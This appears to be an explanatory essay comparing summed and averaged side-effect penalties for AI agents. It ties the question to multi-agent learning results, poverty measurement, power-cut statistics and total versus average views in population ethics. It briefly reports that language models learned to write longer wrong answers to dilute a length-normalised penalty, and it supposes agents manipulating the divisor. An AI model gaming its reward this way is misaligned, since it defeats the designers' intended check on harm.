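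| Players | Prisoner's dilemma, weight on total | Prisoner's dilemma, weight on mean | Public goods, weight on total | Public goods, weight on mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.059 | 0.59 | 0.8 | 8 |
| 100 | 0.0051 | 0.51 | 0.98 | 98 |

The prisoner's dilemma behaves like widespread harm, because each added player is one more person who gains 2 when another player cooperates. As the group grows, the weight on the mean falls toward about 1/2, which is the cost of cooperating divided by the benefit to one other player. The weight starts higher because the group's payoff includes the player's own, which rises when that player stops cooperating. In a small group, this gain offsets much of the damage to the others.

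In the public goods game, everyone benefits from a contribution, but the total benefit is fixed, so each player's share shrinks as the group grows. The weight needed on the mean therefore grows without limit. The weight needed on the total also rises a little, because a contributor in a larger group gets less of the money back. Apt and Schäfer noted that experimental economists had also found people more tempted to contribute nothing as the group grows.

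They also compared their definition with three other published ways of making players care about each other, and showed how to convert the weights between them. One of the conversions depends on the number of players, n. If a player gives a weight of β to the group's mean payoff and 1 − β to its own, then β must be αn/(1 + αn), where α is the selfishness level. In the public goods game with 100 players, this means giving 99% of the weight to the mean. A player who splits the weight between its own payoff and the group's total needs to give only 49% to the total. These two players behave identically in a group of 100, but would stop doing so if the group's size changed and their weights stayed the same.

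For some games, no weight is large enough. In Apt and Schäfer's version of the tragedy of the commons, each player takes a fraction of a shared resource, and every unit taken becomes less valuable as the total taken rises. The group does best when the players together take half of the resource. Close to that point, taking slightly more barely harms the group but still benefits the player who takes it, so every player takes slightly too much whatever the weight.

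The choice between sum and mean still affects how much is left. By the same formulas, ten selfish players can settle into taking 91% of the resource. A weight of 1 on the mean lowers this to 85%, and a weight of 1 on the total lowers it to 65%. When an agent can choose how much harm to do, there may be no single point at which it becomes careful, and a weaker penalty leads to somewhat more damage.

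### Learning agents in growing groups

These calculations assume that each agent finds its best action. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, trained agents in groups of different sizes. In one of their games, up to seven agents pick apples that grow back only if enough are left in the patch. Each agent earned a reward only for the apples it picked. With two to four agents, the group kept the apples growing in all five training runs. With five to seven, the agents quickly picked every apple and none grew back.

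Willis and colleagues explained that an agent keeps the whole benefit of picking an apple but shares the harm of slower regrowth with everyone else. If n agents share damage D equally, a selfish agent bears D/n. A considerate agent that counted itself among the n would face a penalty of the same size if the penalty averaged the harm and had a coefficient of 1. The collapse therefore gives some idea of how dilution can affect learned behaviour. The evidence is indirect, because these agents had no penalty for harming others and each added agent also increased the demand for apples.

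Each agent then kept a fraction s of its own reward and split the rest equally among the other n − 1 agents. When s is 1/n, every agent receives the group's mean reward. In one game with seven agents, the group's total reward was 295 when each agent kept 33% and 540 when each kept 29%. When agents keep 29%, an apple for another agent is worth about two fifths as much to an agent as an apple of its own.

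In a group of 70, an agent that kept 29% of its reward would value another agent's apple at less than a twentieth of its own. To value it at two fifths again, the agent could keep only 3.5%. The same effect appears in Willis and colleagues' example of a public goods game. If the fund doubles the money, contributing everything pays off only when s, the share of its reward an agent keeps, is below 2/n, where n is the group size. That limit is 50% in a group of four and 2% in a group of 100.

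Dividing by the number of others was already common in this field. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) adapted a model from behavioural economics in which people dislike inequality. An agent loses reward for every player who has more than it does and for every player who has less. The researchers compared the first penalty to envy and the second to guilt. Each penalty adds up the differences and divides by N − 1, where N is the number of players including the agent.

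Every group in the experiments had five members, so they didn't test how the effect of the division changes as a group grows. In the apple-picking game, agents could fine each other. The agent imposing the fine lost 1 point, and the agent being fined lost 50. One envious agent among the five was enough to protect the apples by fining those who took too many.

Arithmetic suggests that this policing would weaken in a larger group. Suppose one agent is 10 apples ahead and all the others are level. With an envy weight of 5, which Hughes and colleagues found to work well, an envious agent among five loses 5 × 10/4, or 12.5. Fining the leader costs it 1 and puts it one apple behind the other three, which adds 3.75 of envy. It gains by paying 4.75 to be rid of 12.5. In a group of 11 the envy is only 5, while the fine and the new envy come to 5.5, so it does better to let the leader be. (This treats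 the fine as a single decision and leaves out any later effect on the leader's behaviour.)

Simply adding up everyone's reward has drawbacks. Hughes and colleagues wrote that agents trained on a joint reward are often rewarded for things they had no part in, and that this gets worse with more agents. *SocialJax* (2025), a set of test games for groups of learning agents, similarly reports that a common reward aligns the agents' interests but makes it harder for an agent to work out which of its own actions helped, and lets some agents benefit from others' work without contributing. Yet every game in the set needed some exchange of rewards for a good outcome.

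Averaging solves only part of this problem. Suppose each bystander's reward varies at random with a standard deviation of 1, independently of the other bystanders' rewards and the agent's actions. With 100 bystanders, the standard deviation is 10 for the sum and 0.1 for the average. If the agent harms one bystander by 1, the sum falls by 1 and the average by 0.01. The harm is a tenth of the standard deviation in both cases, so it is equally hard to notice. Averaging does make the task easier to learn, because it makes the variation small compared with the task reward. The variation is a problem mainly when the bystanders act alongside the agent, and not in the kitchen scenes, where the agent knows what the final state is worth to the next cook.

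### Taking a tuned coefficient to a larger population

Suppose a designer adjusts the robot chef in a kitchen with 4 students until it will take up to 5 steps to save each student one step. The penalty coefficient must be 1.25 if the penalty sums the harm to the students, and 5 if it averages the harm. A robot with the summed penalty and a robot with the averaged penalty then behave identically in this kitchen. The designer next sends both robots to a canteen with 400 students.

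| What care would prevent | Most steps a summing robot will take | Most steps an averaging robot will take |
|---|---|---|
| One extra step for each of the 4 students in the kitchen | 5 | 5 |
| One extra step for one student in the kitchen | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| One extra step for each of the 400 students in the canteen | 500 | 5 |
| One extra step for one student in the canteen | 1.25 | 0.0125 |

The summing robot treats each person as it did before. The averaging robot still does as much for the group as a whole, but it will take one step to spare a single student in the canteen only if that student would otherwise lose at least 80. If the designer corrects this by multiplying the averaging robot's coefficient by 100, it behaves exactly like the summing robot.

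A coefficient of 1.25 is too high for the summing robot if the aim is to save steps overall. The robot may spend 5 steps to save 4 in the kitchen, a net loss of 1, and 500 to save 400 in the canteen, a net loss of 100. An error in the coefficient too small to notice during tuning can therefore waste many steps in a crowd.

More testing in the original kitchen wouldn't reveal either problem. A simple check would be to add four students who never use the salt. This wouldn't change the summing robot's behavior, but it would halve the maximum number of steps the averaging robot would take for the others. Adding four students who do use the salt would double that maximum for the summing robot and leave the averaging robot unchanged.

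A large summed penalty can also stop the robot from finishing its task. Alamdari and colleagues prove that the best policy finishes, but their proof assumes no discounting. If every step costs 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, an agent that never finishes loses 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + ..., a total of 100. Any unavoidable final penalty above 100 therefore makes never finishing the better choice. If finishing costs every student at least one step, the summing robot's penalty, with a coefficient of 1.25, reaches 100 by the time there are 80 students. In the canteen, the robot would do better never to finish. The averaging robot's penalty would be 5 in a crowd of any size.

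The formula that adds up the others' values, rather than their losses, reaches this point much sooner. Someone who needs 33 steps for a task has a discounted value of about −28 even if nobody gets in their way. With a coefficient of 1, four such people bring the final term to −113, so an agent that has harmed no one would still do better by never finishing. Counting only losses relative to the starting state prevents this.

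Even when finishing is best, a larger penalty can be harder to learn from. In their preprint's experiments, Alamdari and colleagues used environments without randomness and set the *learning rate*, which controls how far each new experience changes an estimate, to 1. The agent therefore replaces the old estimate completely at each update, so the size of the penalty makes little difference. With a learning rate of 0.1, each update removes a tenth of the error. After 50 updates towards a fixed target, an initial error of 5 has shrunk to 0.03, but an initial error of 500 is still 2.6, which is enough to make the robot choose a route two steps longer than necessary.

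Larger systems often use one network, the *policy*, to choose actions and another, the *critic*, to estimate values. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) pointed out that adding a term for others to the reward changes what the critic learns as well as how the policy is updated. They also tried leaving the reward and the critic unchanged and including the others' results only in the number that scales each policy update. They then normalised that number within each batch of experience. Their terms average over the other agents. If a sum replaced the average and made the part for others 100 times as large as the part for the agent's own task, the task would account for about 1% of the update after normalising.

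Some training programs also *clip* rewards, replacing any value outside a fixed range, such as −1 to 1, with the nearest limit. In the salt example, putting the salt back takes five steps. Each has a penalty of 1, which clipping leaves unchanged, for a total of 5. The penalty for leaving the salt out comes in a single step. With 100 students and a coefficient of 1, clipping reduces the summed penalty from 100 to 1, so the robot leaves the salt out. An averaged penalty with a coefficient of 6 should also make the robot put the salt back, but clipping reduces that to 1 as well.

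The designer can avoid clipping by dividing all rewards by the same large number, which preserves the trade-off. If the penalty is an average, this number only has to be large enough for the worst harm to one person, so it still works when the crowd grows. A summed penalty needs a number large enough for the total harm to the largest crowd the robot will ever meet. In the canteen, the summed penalty for the salt is 500, so the designer would have to divide by 500, which would reduce the penalty for each step to only 0.002.

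## Whom to divide by

An averaged penalty needs a head count. So far the head count n has included everyone who shares the environment with the acting agent, but a designer could also divide by the number of people the action harms, or by a number chosen in advance. If H is the total harm, k the number of people who lose something, and M the number chosen in advance, the three penalties are

- aH/n, dividing by everyone present
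- aH/k, dividing by those affected (and zero if the action harms nobody)
- aH/M, dividing by a fixed reference number

Suppose the robot chef leaves the salt on the top shelf in a hall with 40 students, and two short students each need one extra step. With a = 1 and M = 10, the summed penalty is 2. The penalty is 0.05 if the designer divides that sum by everyone present, 1 if the designer divides by those affected, and 0.2 if the designer divides by the fixed number M.

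### Everyone present

Dividing the harm by the number of people present makes the agent compare its own saving with the harm per head, and it requires the designer to decide who counts as present. The penalty for the salt is 0.05 if the designer counts the 40 residents of the hall, but 0.0001 if the designer counts all 20,000 students at the university because any of them might visit. The two short students need the same extra steps in both cases. A sum doesn't require this decision, because including people who aren't harmed doesn't change it.

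Economists disagree about the same divisor when they measure poverty. The headcount index divides the number of people below a poverty line by the whole population. Hassoun (2010), in *Another Mere Addition Paradox?*, objected that this share falls when better-off people join the population, even if nothing changes for the poor. In her example, 100 rich people join a population of 100 poor people, and the index falls from 100% to 50%. She proposed that merely adding someone who isn't poor should never reduce measured poverty. Averaging harm over everyone present fails the equivalent requirement, because adding unaffected people lowers the average.

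One argument for the headcount index is that a measure of poverty should reflect how likely one is to meet a poor person. Subramanian (2012), in *Variable Populations and the Measurement of Poverty and Inequality*, called this the likelihood principle. The argument resembles the case for averaging harm when only one of the 40 students will cook next.

Subramanian also pointed out that most poverty measures are inconsistent. They don't change when people above the poverty line get richer, but they do change when there are more such people. In his view, a measure should respond to both changes or to neither. The robot's averaged penalty has the same inconsistency, because it doesn't depend on how well the tall students are doing but shrinks when more of them move in.

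### Only those affected

Dividing by the number of people affected prevents this dilution. The two short students' average loss is one step, whether they live in a flat with 4 students or a hall with 40. If using the lower shelf takes the robot one extra step, any coefficient above 1 makes the robot use that shelf in both places.

Suppose the penalty divides the total harm by the number of people affected, k, and multiplies the result by a coefficient a. If each of them loses the same amount h, the total is kh and the penalty is ah, however large k is. If every later cook needs one extra step to get the salt, dividing by the number affected gives the same result as dividing by everyone present, and no coefficient makes the robot put the salt back for 100 people but not for one.

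Averaging only over the agents harmed could change an agent's behaviour. In Alamdari and colleagues' mail room, if the acting agent leaves the key in Room 1, three of the five other agents can't get it. If it leaves the key in Room 2, only one can't, and if it leaves it in the distant Common Area, everyone can. If each agent without access loses 1, the average loss among those agents is 1 for both Room 1 and Room 2. Room 2 is farther away than Room 1, so an agent with this penalty would never choose it. Depending on the penalty's coefficient, it would leave the key in either Room 1 or the Common Area.

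The income gap ratio, a measure of poverty, has this divisor too. It is the average amount by which poor people fall short of the poverty line, as a fraction of the line. Subramanian (2005), in *Poverty Measurement and Theories of Beneficence*, considered a million people and a poverty line of 100 rupees. If one person has nothing and everyone else has 100 rupees, the ratio is 1. If all million people have 0.01 rupees each, it is 0.9999. By this measure, the second population is slightly less poor than the first. The economist Amartya Sen had already listed the ratio's insensitivity to the number of poor people among its "damaging limitations".

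### How more harm can lower the penalty

An average over those affected can fall when an action does more harm. Suppose an action harms one person by 10, so with a = 1 the penalty is 10. If the same action also harms a second person by 2, the penalty is (10 + 2)/2 = 6. This violates the *Pareto condition*, which says that an outcome is not better if someone is worse off and nobody is better off. If the careful action reduces the agent's reward by 8, the agent takes care when it would otherwise harm only the first person, but not when it would harm both.

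An additional victim lowers the average whenever they lose less than the existing victims do on average. If the second person loses only 0.001, the penalty falls from 10 to about 5, because that person adds almost nothing to the total but doubles the divisor. If they lose nothing, they don't count as affected and the penalty is 10 again. A very small error in estimating harm can therefore halve or double the penalty. Ignoring losses below 1 wouldn't solve this, since a second person who loses exactly 1 would still reduce the penalty to 5.5.

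The same problem can discourage an agent from reducing harm. If the agent could prevent the second person's loss of 2 without giving anything up, doing so would raise its penalty from 6 to 10.

Electricity companies see this effect in their statistics on power cuts. One common figure divides the total time customers spend without power by the number of customers. Another divides it by the number of interruptions, where each customer affected by a power cut counts as one interruption. Suppose a company has 10,000 customers. A fallen tree cuts off 100 of them for 10 hours, and minor faults cut off 900 others for one hour each. Customers lose 1,900 hours in total, which is 0.19 hours per customer and 1.9 hours per interruption. If the company then prevents all the minor faults, the loss per customer falls to 0.1 hours, but the loss per interruption rises to 10 hours.

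S&C Electric's *Reevaluating CAIDI's Relevance*, a page by an equipment maker, says improvements to a grid often lengthen the average interruption because they prevent the simple power cuts and leave the difficult ones. T&D World's *Understanding Distribution Reliability Metrics* also warns that the average interruption can get longer even when customers have fewer interruptions and less time without power overall.

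The two kinds of average are related by H/n = (k/n) × (H/k). The harm per person present is the share of people affected multiplied by the average harm among them. Dividing by those affected leaves out the share. Official figures for power cuts follow the same pattern. In New England in 2024, according to EIA's *Reliability Metrics Using Any Method of U.S. Distribution System by State*, the average customer had 1.382 interruptions, and an interruption lasted 303.6 minutes on average. Multiplying the two gives the 419.6 minutes that the average customer spent without power. (The first number can exceed 1 because a customer may lose power more than once.)

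Dividing by everyone present satisfies the Pareto condition as long as the number present stays the same. If someone is worse off and nobody is better off, the total harm hasn't fallen, so dividing it by the same number can't make the penalty smaller.

### A fixed reference number

With a fixed divisor, the penalty aH/M equals (a/M)H, which is a summed penalty with coefficient a/M. In the earlier tuning example, the averaging robot had a coefficient of 5 in a kitchen with 4 students. If it kept dividing by 4 after moving to the canteen with 400 students, it would behave like the summing robot with a coefficient of 1.25.

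A fixed divisor can still make a coefficient easier to understand. A designer may find it natural to decide how many steps the robot should take to save four people in a kitchen one step each. But dividing by four doesn't stop the penalty from growing with the number of people.

The expected-return formula in *Be Considerate* also has a fixed divisor within each kitchen, because the designer chooses the probabilities before training and the agent's actions don't change them. The divisor changes only when the designer lists more or fewer people for the next kitchen.

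The effect of dividing depends on whether the divisor changes between situations or with the agent's own actions. If it never changes, the penalty is a sum. If it differs between kitchens but the agent can't affect it, the agent ranks harms within each kitchen as a summing agent would, but their weight against the task varies from kitchen to kitchen. If the agent's actions can change the divisor, the agent may also rank an outcome that is worse for the bystanders above a better one.

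This can happen even when the designer divides by everyone present. Suppose four people are in a kitchen and an action harms one of them by 10, for a penalty of 10/4 = 2.5. Another action harms that person by 12 and leaves the door open, and six students wander in, unaffected. The penalty is now 12/10 = 1.2, although one person is worse off than under the first action and nobody is better off. An agent that can change the divisor may learn to do so. Similarly, *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that language models wrote longer wrong answers when training divided the penalty for a wrong answer by the answer's length, although *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) considers the effect minor for the same training method.

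A designer can leave out people with nothing at stake, and still keep the agent from changing the divisor, by deciding in advance whom to count. In the mail room with 25 other agents, only five of whom need the key, the designer could list those five and always divide by 5. The other 20 would then no longer dilute the harm, and the agent would again have a reason to prefer Room 2 to Room 1. But the designer would have to know beforehand whom the agent could harm. The divisor would also still differ between buildings, so if all 25 agents in another building needed the key, each agent's loss would count a fifth as much.

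### One family or four people

A head count also depends on what counts as one bystander. Suppose a family of four shares a kitchen with six people who live alone, and an action delays each family member by one step. The designer could list ten people or seven households. If the designer lists households, they also have to decide whether the family's harm is the total for its members (4) or the harm to a typical member (1). The table shows the penalties with a = 1 and a fixed reference number of 10.

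| Rule | Four people who lose 1 each | One household that loses 4 | One household that loses 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Divide by everyone present | 4/10 = 0.4 | 4/7 = 0.57 | 1/7 = 0.14 |
| Divide by those affected | 4/4 = 1 | 4/1 = 4 | 1/1 = 1 |
| Divide by a fixed 10 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Grouping people into households makes no difference under a sum or a fixed divisor if a household's harm is the total for its members, but it does under the other two rules. When the designer divides by everyone present, even grouping unaffected people changes the penalty. If the action sets one of the people living alone back a step and doesn't affect the family, the penalty is 0.1 with ten people on the list and 0.14 with seven households.

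When the designer divides by the number affected, grouping people can hide the Pareto failure. If one person loses 10 and another loses 2, counting them separately gives a penalty of 6, which is lower than the 10 for harming the first person alone. If they live together and count as one household, the penalty is 12, so harming the second person raises it.

Alamdari and colleagues allow an entry to stand for an individual or a subgroup, so the designer must decide which to use. In a household, the designer can easily count people rather than groups. This is harder for the price-monitoring agent that overloads another company's service, because the victim could be the company or each of its thousands of users. A designer who has data only for groups can multiply the harm to a typical member by the size of the group, then divide by the total number of people. In the example, this gives 1 × 4/10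 = 0.4, the same as counting the family members separately.

### Four tests

The table below compares the rules on four tests. In the first, the action harms one more of the people already present. In the second, people whom the action doesn't affect join the group. In the third, an identical copy of the group joins it, which doubles the number of people but keeps the same pattern of harms. In the fourth, the designer lists several people as a single entry, whose harm is the total of theirs.

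| Rule | Does the penalty rise with one more victim? | Does it stay the same when unaffected people join? | Does it stay the same when the group is copied? | Does it depend on grouping? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Yes | Yes | No, it doubles | No |
| Divide by everyone present | Yes | No, it falls | Yes | Yes |
| Divide by those affected | Only if the new victim loses more than the current average | Yes | Yes | Yes |
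| Divide by a fixed number | Yes | Yes | No, it doubles | No |

No rule in the table has a "yes" in all of the first three columns, and no other rule could either. If one person loses 1, the penalty must stay the same when an unaffected person joins, and also when a copy of the first person joins instead. The penalty for one victim and one unaffected person must therefore equal the penalty for two victims. But the penalty for two victims must be higher, because one more person is harmed.

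Subramanian gives several proofs of this kind for poverty measures, where the copying test is called replication invariance. *An aspect of variable population poverty comparisons* (Hassoun and Subramanian, 2012) notes that economists generally consider replication invariance harmless, although it conflicts with other plausible requirements.

Whether to require it depends on what the number is for. Subramanian distinguishes how poor a society is from how much poverty there is in it. Adding an identical copy of a society doubles the number of people in poverty without making the society poorer. *Population Growth and Poverty Measurement* (Chakravarty, Kanbur and Mukherjee, 2002) describes a similar disagreement about whether poverty has fallen when the number of poor people rises but their share of the population falls. Economists tend to say it has, while people who work directly with the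 poor see more of them in the soup kitchens.

A side-effect penalty has to measure how much harm an action does. The copying test seems reasonable partly because copying a situation shouldn't call for a different decision. But if the copy includes the robot and its task, the number of steps needed to avoid harm doubles along with the summed penalty, so the decision stays the same. If only the bystanders are copied, one robot can prevent twice as much harm with the same five steps, which is a good reason for its decision to change.

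## Total and average views in population ethics

The choice between adding and averaging arose long before AI agents, in *population ethics*. Philosophers and economists in this field ask which of two outcomes is better when different numbers of people would live in them. They describe each life by its *welfare*, a number for how good the life is for the person who lives it. Welfare is positive for a life worth living, negative for a life worse than nothing, and zero for a life on the border between them.

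If n people have welfare w_1 to w_n, the value of their population is

- w_1 + ... + w_n on the total view
- (w_1 + ... + w_n)/n on the average view

and the better of two populations is the one with the higher value.

Henry Sidgwick held the total view. In *The Methods of Ethics*, he argued that a population should grow until its size multiplied by its average happiness reaches a maximum, even if the average falls. Derek Parfit discussed a more general version in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Under his Impersonal Total Principle, the best outcome is the one with the most of whatever makes life worth living, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* explains.

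The economist John Harsanyi supported the average view with a thought experiment. Someone must choose between societies without knowing who they will be. They have an equal chance of being anyone, so their expected welfare in each society equals that society's average welfare. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), agreed that people who didn't know their own place in society would choose the average over the total, though he thought they would choose his own principles of justice over both. Tarsney and Thomas write in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2024) that philosophers often discuss the average view but rarely endorse it.

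Harsanyi's calculation is the same as averaging over 100 students when only one of them will cook next. It assumes that the person choosing is sure to exist. Suppose there are 1,000 possible people, and a society could contain either 10 of them with a welfare of 10 each or all 1,000 with a welfare of 0.2 each. Someone sure to exist whichever society is chosen expects a welfare of 10 in the small one and 0.2 in the large one. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the 1,000 possible people, and a welfare of 0 if they never exist, expects 0.1 from the small society and 0.2 from the large one. The second calculation divides each society's total welfare by 1,000, so it ranks the societies as the total view does, just as an averaged penalty with a fixed divisor ranks actions as a summed penalty does.

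The two views agree whenever every option has the same number of people, because dividing by the same number doesn't change which total is larger. Tarsney and Thomas give an example in which the numbers differ. Ten billion people each have a welfare of 1, and we can either raise everyone to 2 or create n new people with a welfare of 1.5. On the total view, creating people is better if n is above about 6.7 billion. On the average view, raising everyone to 2 is better for any n, because adding people at 1.5 can't bring the average above 1.5.

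### The repugnant conclusion

Ten lives with a welfare of 10 each have a total of 100, while 1,000 lives at 0.2 each have a total of 200. On the total view, the second population is therefore better, although each life in it is only a fiftieth as good. Parfit called the general version of this the *repugnant conclusion*. *Repugnant Conclusion* (Ryberg 2019) quotes his version, which says that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better even though its members' lives are barely worth living.

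How bad this is depends on what a life at 0.2 is like. Some defenders of the total view reply that such a life is quite good by present standards, and some of their opponents deny it. Cowie argues in *Does the repugnant conclusion have any probative force?* that many claims on both sides are unfounded, because nobody has a clear enough idea of a minimally good life. If he is right, we can't be sure that the population we find repugnant is the one in the example.

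Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, accepts the conclusion and argues for it with three imaginary worlds.

| World | People | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million at 100 | 100 million | 100 |
| A+ | the same 1 million at 101, and 99 million others at 1 | 200 million | 2 |
| Z | the same 100 million people, all at 3 | 300 million | 3 |

A+ seems better than A, because all the original people gain 1 and the newcomers have lives worth living. Z seems better than A+, because the same people have higher total and average welfare, distributed equally. If Z is better than A+ and A+ is better than A, then Z is better than A, even though lives in Z are barely worth living.

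Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of these steps. On the average view, the first step is wrong because the average falls from 100 in A to 2 in A+. Huemer finds this hard to accept because nobody in either world has a selfish reason to prefer A. The philosopher Jan Narveson denied that existing can be better or worse for someone than never existing, which would leave the added people out of the comparison. Huemer replies that A+ would still be better for the million people who live in both worlds. But if we consider only those million people, A is also better than Z, so the rankings form a circle in which A+ is better than A, A is better than Z, and Z is better than A+.

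Huemer also explains why our intuition about Z might be wrong. We may be judging the worlds by which one we would rather live in, which ignores how many people live there. We are also bad at picturing large numbers and at seeing how small amounts add up. If we could fold a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick in half fifty times, it would be about 18 million miles thick, far more than most people guess. And we may mistake a life slightly worth living for one slightly worse than nothing. These are reasons to trust the intuition less, but they don't show that it is false, so Huemer's case depends mostly on his positive arguments.

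One of those arguments changes a single good experience in small steps:

1. One person has a welfare of 20 for five minutes.
2. One person has a welfare of 10 for ten minutes.
3. Two people each have a welfare of 10 for five minutes, one after the other.
4. Two people each have a welfare of 10 for five minutes at the same time.

Huemer argues that each situation is at least as good as the one before. If so, doubling the number of people makes up for halving their average welfare, and repeating the steps leads to the repugnant conclusion. The most doubtful step is from 2 to 3, where one person disappears after five minutes and another replaces them. Huemer points out that each five-minute period contains an equally good experience for an equally important person. Someone who thinks a longer life has value beyond the sum of its moments would not accept this argument.

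Giving up the total view isn't enough to avoid the repugnant conclusion. *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* derives it from two conditions that look much weaker than the total view. One is that enough additional people can always make up for a small drop in everyone's welfare. Applying this condition repeatedly lowers welfare in small steps until lives that began as excellent are barely worth living.

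### The sadistic conclusion and the long dead

Suppose ten people have a welfare of 10 each. If we add one person at −1, the average falls to 99/11 = 9. If we instead add 100 people at 1, it falls to 200/110, or about 1.8. On the average view, adding one person whose life is worse than nothing is therefore better than adding 100 people whose lives are worth living. Arrhenius (2000) introduced this objection, now known as the *sadistic conclusion*, in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*.

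The problem also affects theories that combine the average with the total. Huemer starts with n people at welfare 100 and compares adding one slightly unhappy person with adding n² people who are barely happy. If n = 100, the choice could be between one person at −1 and 10,000 people at 0.0001. The totals are then 9,999 and 10,001, but the averages are 99 and 0.99. Adding the unhappy person ranks higher under a theory that gives the average even moderate weight. With a smaller weight, the same thing happens at a larger n.

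*Weak repugnant conclusion need not be so*, a forum post, replies to Arrhenius that the sadistic conclusion should not surprise anyone who thinks that adding good lives can make the world worse. If it can, then doing something else bad, such as creating an unhappy person, may be worthwhile to prevent it. This reply makes the average view consistent, but it doesn't explain why adding people at 1 is bad when they are glad to be alive and nobody else loses anything.

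Arrhenius proved more generally that any theory judging populations only by welfare has at least one of three counterintuitive consequences if it meets three conditions he considers reasonable. This makes it harder to reject a theory merely for having one of them. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025), however, claims to avoid both conclusions without giving up the standard axioms of population economics.

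The average view has a problem even when no one has negative welfare. In *Parfit's Puzzle*, Kitcher contrasts the repugnant conclusion with the opposite problem, that a world with only one or two people could be better than a heavily populated one. Two people with a welfare of 10.1 have a higher average than ten billion with a welfare of 10, so on the average view it would be better if only the two existed.

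Parfit's example of a hell is an even stronger objection to the average view. Suppose ten people are in constant torment, with a welfare of −100 each, and 1,000 others join them whose torment is slightly milder, at −99. The average rises from −100 to about −99, so on the average view the hell has improved, even though none of the original ten suffers any less and 1,000 more people have lives far worse than nothing. On the total view the hell has become worse, because the total falls from −1,000 to −100,000.

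Parfit also objected that, on the average view, people who died long ago affect what we should do now. Suppose a couple could have a child with a welfare of 5, without affecting anyone else. The child would raise the average if everyone else who ever lives has an average welfare of 4, but lower it if that average is 6. The couple would need to know how happy the ancient Egyptians were, and Parfit thought it obvious that Egyptology can't matter to a decision about having children.

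A defender of the average view could count only the people a decision can still affect, which excludes the Egyptians. Tarsney and Thomas reply that we should want to make the world better, not just the part in our future. They also show that two people who follow this restricted rule can work against each other.

In their example, the first person creates either someone at 0, who will die before the second person decides, or someone at −1, who will still be alive then. The second person then creates either three people at 5 or one at 6. If the first creates the person at 0, the second no longer counts that life and creates the single person at 6. If the first creates the person at −1, the second creates the three people at 5, which makes the average 3.5 rather than 2.5. The first person counts everyone, so they foresee an average of 3 if they create the person at 0 and 3.5 if they create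 the person at −1, and they choose the person at −1. Yet by both people's standards, it would have been better to create the person at 0 and then the three people at 5.

### Unaffected people and copied populations

The objection from Egyptology appeals to *separability*. A ranking of populations is separable if people who would exist at the same welfare in both options can't affect which option is better. In Tarsney and Thomas's formulation, for any populations X, Y and Z, X together with Z is better than Y together with Z exactly when X is better than Y. The total view is separable, because adding the welfare of Z to both sides doesn't change which sum is larger. The couple's decision shows that the average view isn't separable.

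The average view satisfies a different principle, that a population and two copies of it are equally good. Copying everyone doubles the number of people and the total welfare, so the average stays the same. (A weaker version requires only that copying both options doesn't change which is better, and both views satisfy that.)

No ranking can satisfy separability and the stronger copying principle if it also counts a gain for one person, with no loss to anyone, as an improvement. By the copying principle, one person at welfare 10 is as good as two people at 10. By separability, adding an unaffected person at 1 to both cases doesn't change this, so {10, 1} is as good as {10, 10, 1}. Likewise, one person at 1 is as good as two, and adding an unaffected person at 10 makes {10, 1} as good as {10, 1, 1}. So {10, 10, 1} and {10, 1, 1} are equally good, even though one person has 10 in the first and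 only 1 in the second, and nobody else's welfare differs.

As with poverty, the copying principle is better suited to measuring how well off a population is than to measuring how much good or bad it contains. Adding a copy of Parfit's hell would double the number of people in torment, but the principle implies that the outcome would be no worse.

Separability has opponents too. Someone who values equality may think that the welfare of unaffected people matters, because whether raising one person's welfare makes a society more equal depends on how well off everyone else is. This reason doesn't support the average view in particular, since an average doesn't reflect how equally welfare is distributed.

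### When the unaffected population is very large

Tarsney and Thomas found that the difference between the two kinds of view shrinks as the number of unaffected people grows. Let Z be this background population and c its average welfare. If we add a population X, the overall average changes by

(total welfare of X − c × size of X) / (size of X + size of Z)

The numerator adds up how far each new person's welfare is above or below c. When Z is very large, the denominator is nearly the same for every possible X, so the best addition is the one with the largest numerator. The average view then gives the same ranking as a *critical-level* view, on which a new life improves the world only if its welfare is above a fixed level, in this case c. If c is 0, the numerator is the total welfare of X, so the ranking matches the total view's.

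In a small example, a modest number of unaffected people can reverse the average view's ranking. If nobody else exists, the average view prefers 10 lives at welfare 10 to 1,000 lives at welfare 0.2. If there are also 1,000 unaffected people at welfare 0, the average is 100/1,010, or 0.099, with the 10 good lives and 200/2,000, or 0.1, with the 1,000 poor ones. By Tarsney and Thomas's formula, the two options tie at 980 unaffected people, and above that number the average view favours the lives at 0.2.

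The average view therefore doesn't fully escape the repugnant conclusion. For any population with excellent lives, there is some background population for which adding a much larger number of lives barely worth living would be better. With a different background, the sadistic conclusion returns. If a very large number of unaffected people have an average of 5, adding ten people at −1 contributes 10 × (−6) = −60 to the numerator, while adding 100 people at 1 contributes 100 × (−4) = −400, so adding the unhappy people is again better. A critical-level view has only one of these two problems, depending on its level, but the average view has both because its level changes with the background.

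The real background population is probably very large. Tarsney and Thomas assume that at least 100 billion wild mammals were alive at any time since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, and that a tenth of them died each year. That gives at least 6.6 × 10^17 past mammals, compared with fewer than 10^10 people alive today. Weighting each animal by its lifespan and number of cortical neurons, so that simpler animals count for less, reduces the total to about 10^13. Excluding animals altogether leaves the roughly 10^11 humans who have ever lived, still more than ten times the present population.

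Tarsney and Thomas asked how much welfare people today should give up to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that would prevent future generations from existing. They assumed 10^10 present people with welfare 1, 10^17 future people with welfare 2, a background average of 0 and a 50% risk of catastrophe. On the total view, reducing this risk by one in a billion would be worth a loss of about 0.02 for each present person, or 2% of their welfare. The table gives the corresponding loss on the average view.

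| Unaffected background population | Loss worth accepting per present person |
|---|---|
| None | 0.000000002 |
| 10^13 | 0.000004 |
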